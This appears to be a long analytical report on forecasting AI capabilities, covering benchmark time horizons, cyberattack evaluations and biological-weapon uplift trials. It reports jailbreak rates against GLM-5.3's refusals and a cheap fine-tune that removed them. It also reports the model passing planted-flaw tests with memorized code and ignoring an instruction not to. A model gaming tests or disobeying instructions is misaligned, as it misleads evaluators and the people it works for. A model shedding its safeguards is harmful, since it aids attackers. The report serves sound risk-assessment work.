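METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check whether they were completed successfully. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that this makes them a poor guide to real work, and quotes METR's own list of differences: the tasks don't involve other agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them rarely carry a penalty. Witkin also objects that the data on how long the tasks take humans come from a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or endanger society.

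METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that success dropped substantially when it judged an agent's work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A biased sample of people is a smaller problem for the trend than for the individual horizons. If METR's testers take twice as long as they should on every task, every horizon is double what it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. The bias would distort the trend if it differed between long and short tasks, which is possible because METR timed people on so few of the long ones.

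The trend also seems to hold outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, though their lengths differed widely. The data for many of these tasks were weaker than for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

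Since September 2026, AI companies have published results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The 50% horizon on this work was therefore around two or three hours in October, while METR had estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. But the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So the length of task they could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least in the same range as METR's trends.

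Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same kind of data. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

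Part of the gap comes from how METR assigns times to tasks. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might finish one of them in as little as a tenth of the assigned time. Correcting fully for this would leave a three- to fourfold gap. Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look wider, because the result at that rate depends on how often agents fail at short, easy-looking jobs, and real workplaces have many odd obstacles that benchmarks leave out. Naam is right that a 16-hour benchmark result doesn't mean an agent can take over two days of somebody's job.

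Other tests had similar results. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, wasn't surprised by the results on open-ended tasks.

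How reassuring this is depends on the danger. Hacking resembles METR's tasks more than laboratory biology does, because its results are easier to check. The UK's AI Security Institute also measures time horizons for cyber tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The scale can be used to compare models over time, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index needs no human timings, and harder benchmarks can still distinguish models that have mastered an easier one. But its points have no everyday meaning, unlike a task length in hours.

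According to Naam, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points among models that METR has tested. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Together, these rates imply about 2.8 doublings of the horizon a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's trend since 2023.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own data and the two trends should therefore roughly agree for those years. The rule is more informative, and also riskier, when forecasters apply it to newer models that METR's tasks can't measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, did something similar with Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That range includes the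 37 hours in the extrapolation above, but neither number confirms the other because both are extrapolations.

A single index also hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. If the five-point rule held within each subject, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would be more than twice as long in mathematics as in software engineering. A forecast based on the overall score could easily be several months off in predicting when a particular dangerous ability will arrive.

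### Forecasts that proved too slow or too fast

METR's first trend was too slow. In that trend, task length doubled every seven months, which implied a rise from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about two and a half hours by November. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same task set, although the confidence interval included the predicted value. In March 2025, METR also calculated that models would reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, all three trends in the table above reach that length earlier, the slowest in July 2028.

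In January 2026, a forecaster who soon went to work at METR gave a median estimate of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 that was within about one doubling of the forecast, with ten months left in the year. The forecaster wrote about the mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure a horizon of 24 hours, so it is hard to say when models passed it.

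Some specialists also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate was about 2 times, though the low end of its range was 1.3, the same as the top of Greenblatt's.

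The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that one of its curves put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model that year would do eight times better. None did, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27 minutes in November. *AI 2027* also predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, by the end of August 2025, but they were at about 75%.

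The curve looked more accurate a few months later. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so on METR's benchmark the forecast for the end of 2025 came true only slightly late. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. The next part of the scenario has fared worse. In its fast path, models would be able by late 2026 to complete tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times the length they can handle in real research at 80% success. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, and the original forecasts came with a warning that benchmark times and real working times could differ considerably.

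Naam points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as they have on benchmarks, models would close the gap in about two and a half years at one doubling every 131 days, or in a little under four years at one every 196 days.

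## The extrapolation of cyberattack capability

Forecasts about cyberattacks rest on more evidence than forecasts about any other dangerous ability. A computer can check whether an attack on a test machine worked, so evaluators can run hundreds of attempts and count the successes. Events in 2026 also tested one forecast. Anthropic held back a model in April because it expected others to match the model's hacking skills, and in August a Chinese company published the weights of a roughly comparable model.

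A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let an intruder do something the software is supposed to prevent. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of that flaw. Building an exploit is often much harder than finding a vulnerability, because modern software has further defences that the exploit must also get past.

### Cyber time horizons

The UK's AISI measures models' hacking ability much as METR measures their ability to do software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's main figure is the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

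In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for growth since late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold each year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Leaving out any single model changes the second estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks.

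Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so its 16 minutes can serve as a rough starting point for both trends.

| Doubling time | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 minutes | Around the end of 2028 |
| 4.7 months | 39 minutes | Late summer 2027 |

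AISI had six tasks of eight hours or more. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. That is more than a year earlier than the faster trend implies. The trend's starting point of 16 minutes is unreliable because it comes from one model, but doubling it would bring the faster trend's date forward by less than five months.

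AISI doesn't know whether the two models' results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It also can't say exactly how long their time horizons are, because the models so rarely failed. Other long tasks might have given a different result, since AISI used only six and had timed people on only some of them.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Without this limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so the limit probably hides some of the growth as well. But the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs, because an attacker usually has to find a way through a whole network rather than solve one puzzle on one machine.

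### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network that the attacker has already entered. The attack takes 32 steps and passes through four sections of the network with about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

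The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range and GPT-5.5 the second. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The later version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, including the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first. A model can therefore become noticeably more dangerous between two versions with the same name.

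AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for these attacks, 40 times the limit on its shorter tasks, and found that more tokens would probably have improved the results. GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Both came close to finishing the whole attack on average.

The ranges had no active defenders watching for intruders and shutting off their access. If defenders had a 5% chance of catching the attacker at each of the 32 steps, an attack that would otherwise succeed would get through only 19% of the time. With a 10% chance at each step, it would get through only 3% of the time. These percentages are illustrative, but they suggest that success on an undefended network is weak evidence of success on a well-guarded one. An attacker who can easily try many companies may still not be deterred, because some of the attempts could succeed.

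The Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence that agents can break into real systems too. But it involved about 700 agents using OpenAI's computing power, and most ran on a research model that few people could use.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is the higher of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which protections a model needs. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the lower level, in February, about seven months earlier.

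The rating covers well-protected targets, which AISI's ranges don't include. But OpenAI was rating its own product, and a company might choose the higher level as a precaution or because it makes the product sound impressive. The rating did have a downside for OpenAI, because it led the company to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI could restrict access because GPT-6 Astra is a closed model.

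### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic made a similar choice earlier in the year. On 7 April 2026, it announced Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

According to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic expected many other models to develop the same abilities eventually because AI was improving so quickly. Limiting access would give defenders a head start. This plan depends on the forecast, since a head start is useful only if others are catching up, and it also gives little benefit if they catch up before defenders have fixed much.

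A prediction that something will happen "eventually" is hard to get wrong, and Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, were describing the company's reasoning after the event. A forecast with dates is a better test. AISI had found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. If that gap holds from the announcement of Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would appear between October 2026 and February 2027.

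Open models improved quickly over the summer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. CAISI reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, then beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, with a score of 32%.

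Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could test the model in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and more than a month before the earliest date in the forecast. Whether the forecast came true early therefore depends on how close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview.

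### How close GLM-5.3 came

Three outside groups tested the model. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, Anthropic on 29 September, and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, in October. Kumari (2026) reports the first two in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The Straits Times carries a Reuters account of the third in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

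| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: working exploits for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: taking full control of a program | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| CAISI: combined score on several cyber tests | About four months behind the US frontier | |
| Irregular: attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a test that was not identical |

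The first result is essentially a tie, since chance alone could produce a gap as small as the one between 12% and 14%. The second test had only 100 tasks, so the two models differ by about two tasks. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* gives the 6% figure for Mythos Preview and reports that GLM-5.2 failed every task. GLM-5.3 was released only two months after GLM-5.2 and completed 4%, which is a considerable change.

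Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Anthropic counted working exploits in only 12% of attempts on the same benchmark. The two figures probably measure different things, because ExploitBench also records how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The higher score therefore probably doesn't mean that the model breaks into Chrome half the time.

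Anthropic researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws. In one session, the model found several in a web browser and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from public information about known flaws. It worked for eight hours, a researcher spent 20 minutes, and the model's work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

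The price is strikingly low, but it covers only one successful attempt and leaves out the failed ones. The 20 minutes of attention also came from professional security researchers. The tests are good evidence that the model can save an expert a lot of work, but much weaker evidence that it can help a beginner, who might not know which target to choose or what to do with the result.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and the findings support its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But they could also hurt its business, since they show that a free model nearly matches one of its most closely guarded products. CAISI's results broadly agree with Anthropic's, although a US government agency isn't neutral about Chinese competitors either. Z.ai also reports large gains, but it has its own reasons to make the model look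 strong. Since companies on both sides of the argument and a government tester all found a large improvement, it is hard to attribute the main result to one company's bias.

Another objection is that these abilities may not add much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without advanced models, which are often expensive and hard to get. It adds that Aisle, a security company, claims its own AI agents outperform Mythos on several tests. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos is unique. But GLM-5.3 is cheap and easy to get, so the point about cost and access is now much weaker. And if Aisle's agents can match Mythos, the ability is already spreading.

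### Whole attacks

GLM-5.3 looks considerably weaker on multi-stage attacks. Irregular's 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests.

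Some of this gap arises because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while GPT-6 Astra was released in September. The tasks also differ. Building one exploit can take hours of work on a single program, but an attack on a company also requires the agent to keep track of many machines and change its plan. AISI similarly found GLM-5.2 further behind on its ranges than on its shorter tasks. The Decoder points out that the ranges can't show whether a model fails because it is worse at hacking or because it loses track of a long plan.

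The forecast behind Anthropic's decision therefore seems mostly right about exploits but, so far, less right about complete attacks. That is still serious, because a human attacker can do the planning and leave the most specialised part, building the exploit, to the model.

Irregular also found a problem with how evaluators measure these skills. In a separate test, it inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that has memorized the original program can find an inserted flaw by spotting what has changed. This doesn't help with a flaw that was always in the program, since the memorized version contains it too.

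The 80% figure includes cases where the remembered code provided an early clue and cases where it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the model's hacking results are fake. The test was separate from the 13 attack scenarios, and memory can't easily explain how the model found unreported flaws for Anthropic. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the comparison between open and closed models may not change much. But tests with planted flaws probably overstate how well all of these models discover new ones.

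### How well the safeguards held

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work when Z.ai runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals and can run the model without the other protections.

When Anthropic tested those refusals, GLM-5.3 rejected a directly malicious request, but one simple technique got it to comply 64% of the time and another 92%. A version modified to remove its refusals complied every time. The same approaches didn't work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing its own product, and other approaches might have worked, but Claude users can't modify the weights.

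DonanımHaber reports that removing the model's refusals cost about $4,400 in computing, and that the Anthropic researchers who did it had no previous experience with the method. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate fell from over 90% to about 3% and 2%. Its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Most attackers wouldn't need to spend the $4,400, because several developers published modified versions within days of the release.

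Irregular used the official version and reported no refusals on any of its attack tasks. The model did refuse Anthropic's direct request, so refusal seems to depend more on how an attack is described than on the attack itself. This is difficult to fix through training alone, because a model that teaches security or tests a company's own network has to help with much of the same work.

Z.ai's two-week delay may have helped the company find problems in its own service, but it could do little about people who modify the weights afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the approach at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for the requirement.

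### Finding flaws to fix them

Defenders can use all of these abilities too. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models shouldn't control them. The argument has some force, because volunteers maintain a lot of important open-source software and a programme such as Project Glasswing has to choose whom to admit.

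Participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai says that its system and Chinese security teams found 2,436 in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the 2,436, about 2%, and was still notifying the affected projects about others. Public disclosure usually comes after a fix, so the low figure partly reflects caution. But it also shows that notifying projects and fixing vulnerabilities takes much longer than finding them.

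A software flaw remains dangerous until someone has written a patch and users have installed it. Defenders have to repair many flaws because an attacker needs only one that works. Publishing a patch can also show attackers where the flaw was, and some users take months to install it. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would probably increase over the following months. The $20.40 exploit, which started from public information about a flaw, shows that models have the skill Chmura was worried about, but not that attacks have increased.

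Over a longer period, the advantage could move to defenders, because a company can test its software with the same models before releasing it. That helps less with old equipment that nobody updates. Defenders also need a model that follows their instructions. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did it anyway. A security team might reasonably hesitate to run such a model on its own network.

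### Evidence of real attacks

Criminals and spies have used AI agents in real attacks, but the best-documented cases involve a closed model. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. In November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same agent against about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Anthropic could study both cases and ban the accounts because the attackers used its service.

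The public evidence for attacks with open-weight models is much thinner. Anthropic and Irregular tested GLM-5.3 in isolated or simulated environments, and neither measured how often criminals use it. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes Rik Ferguson, of the security company Forescout, who calls AI tools "a standard part of the attacker toolkit". That may well be true, but such tools could include a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a fraudulent email, and the statement doesn't distinguish open models from closed ones.

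Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an agent able to help with many tasks could change cybercrime more than one that is brilliant at finding flaws. Cybercrime already has specialists who sell access to networks, move money and trade in attack tools, so no single task is the main bottleneck. Saxe expects criminals to supervise teams of agents and to run the models privately, where no AI company can watch them. This projection from the cases involving Claude is plausible, but it doesn't describe attacks that have already happened.

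The lack of documented attacks is only mildly reassuring. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about a month when Anthropic published its tests, and investigations of serious break-ins often take longer than that. Z.ai has no record of what people do with their own copies, so investigators would have to work out from traces on a victim's computers that an AI agent carried out the attack and which model it used. An exploit built with GLM-5.3 may look much like one a person wrote.

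## The extrapolation of help with biological weapons

Evaluators can't test directly whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they infer the danger from written tests and from how well people do at safe laboratory work with its help. Biology is still central to the case against open release.

AI help with biological weapons is a concern partly because of the scale of the possible harm. Diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas killed far more indigenous people than guns did, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Defence is also slow. A company can sometimes patch a server overnight, but developing and producing a vaccine takes months at best, and an infection can spread in the meantime.

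The third reason is that a lack of skill seems to stop most would-be attackers. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and Transformer reports that people with the motive seldom have the expertise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply it. The argument that it will has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker at each one.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 | Strength |
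|---|---|---|
| Models know a lot of biology | High scores on many tests | Strong |
| Models solve written laboratory problems better than experts | Several tests with expert comparisons | Strong for written problems |
| Models help novices succeed in a laboratory | One large randomised trial, using models from mid-2025 | Weak, and no clear benefit |
| Someone uses a model to carry out an attack | No publicly known case | None |

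### Tests against virologists

The best-known comparison with experts is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It tests the ability to work out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Those scores put the models level with teams of top virologists.

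The experts' score understates their knowledge. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for picking all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get 22% of questions right, while someone who judges 90% correctly will get 59%. The models are clearly ahead, but the gap in knowledge is smaller than the scores suggest.

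The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test contains similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. Experts averaged 31% on it, and models from 2025 averaged about 41%.

Developers don't all use the same version of the VCT. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the 107 of 279 questions that don't require images, while Hindustan Times puts the full test at 322 questions. The Beam report also cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

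Low scores used to reassure developers, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to replace one. METR (2026) points out that developers no longer have this reassurance. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities. When a model scores this high, developers need other evidence that it is safe, although the score doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

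### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pass this knowledge on to their users. Biology novices worked on problems on a computer, some with several AI models and others with only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, and 47 with programming experience did the coding tasks.

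With the models' help, novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio; accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 28%, against 5% for those without. The novices with AI also beat the experts on that test, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 33% and the novices with AI scored 25%.

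The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On that molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, about twice the novices' score. Some participants evidently rejected good advice or didn't know what to ask.

On one long design problem, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups had received the published paper that the problem was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this meant participants only had to read the paper instead of searching for information. If so, much of AI's benefit on other problems may have come from finding the right material. The result is uncertain, however, because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to answer.

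Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards barely reduce dangerous use. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and safeguards are less likely to block harmless questions.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

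The best evidence on laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the main stages of making a virus. The developers' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

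Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference is weak evidence of which group was better. If two more people with AI had succeeded, that group would have been slightly ahead.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting many more successes, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group instead of about five. The result still makes a huge effect unlikely.

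AI seemed more helpful on the smaller steps. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. On one basic task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they finished it about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%.

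The researchers chose this analysis after finding nothing in the main comparison, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. But all those small leads would be a little surprising if AI had no effect, so a modest benefit fits the evidence best.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main comparison before the trial began, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

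### Missing skill or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have been available for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately can take a student dozens of attempts. On this view, a better chatbot helps a novice only a little, because the novice still lacks practice. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the work done.

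The other explanation is that the models were wrong too often. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a review of the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including about which materials to use, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

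Both explanations are probably partly right. Newer models would avoid some of the errors, and they may also be better at explaining physical work or interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment. But Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined old conversations rather than running a new trial. Better advice may not improve laboratory work by the same amount, and most forecasters wrongly expected that it would in the first trial. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

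OpenAI has started to test skills closer to practical lab work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. The tasks test some of the judgement that written exams miss, but agents still don't have to physically handle anything.

A new trial would be slow but not especially expensive. According to METR, the first one cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one of the leading biology benchmarks. It took four people more than a year, and companies released four frontier models while the participants were working. METR's post, by one of the trial's organisers, proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests of each new model. A company that learned of a problem could then tighten the model's safeguards. According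 to the post, this works only if a release is reversible, which rules out open weights. A developer who wanted this kind of evidence before publishing weights would have to delay the release until a trial was finished.

### From the laboratory to an attack

A novice who completed every task in the trial would still be far from having a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. An attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and carry out the whole project in secret, then produce and spread something that worked. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, calls getting information from a model "one small step" toward a weapon.

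Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. This is mildly reassuring, but biological attacks were very rare before AI, so a few years without one would be likely even if the risk had risen.

Estimates of the overall risk rely almost entirely on expert judgement. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the trial's results came out. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while superforecasters said 16%.

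The same people estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. After 65 of them learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

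These numbers are guesses, but their direction is informative. The forecasters thought laboratory help mattered, but that a fivefold gain in skill would only about double the risk, presumably because so many other obstacles remain. They also expected slow progress, with 7% of novices using AI succeeding if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters overestimated AI in this trial, although they have tended to underestimate it in cybersecurity and software.

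### How developers rate their own models

AI companies tightened their safeguards before the trial had produced any results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes several of their statements. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use biological weapons. In July, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Neither company claimed to have shown that its model could give such help.

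Anthropic now rates the danger of help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) separately from the danger of help with new ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed the CB-2 threshold, although without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The laboratory trial is mainly evidence about CB-1, since it tested novices on established procedures. There is much less public evidence about what a trained scientist could do with a model, and METR expects trials with scientists to be considerably harder to run. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 helped make one laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. This is the company's own result for a single procedure, but it suggests experts may gain more than novices, because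 they can recognise a good suggestion and carry it out.

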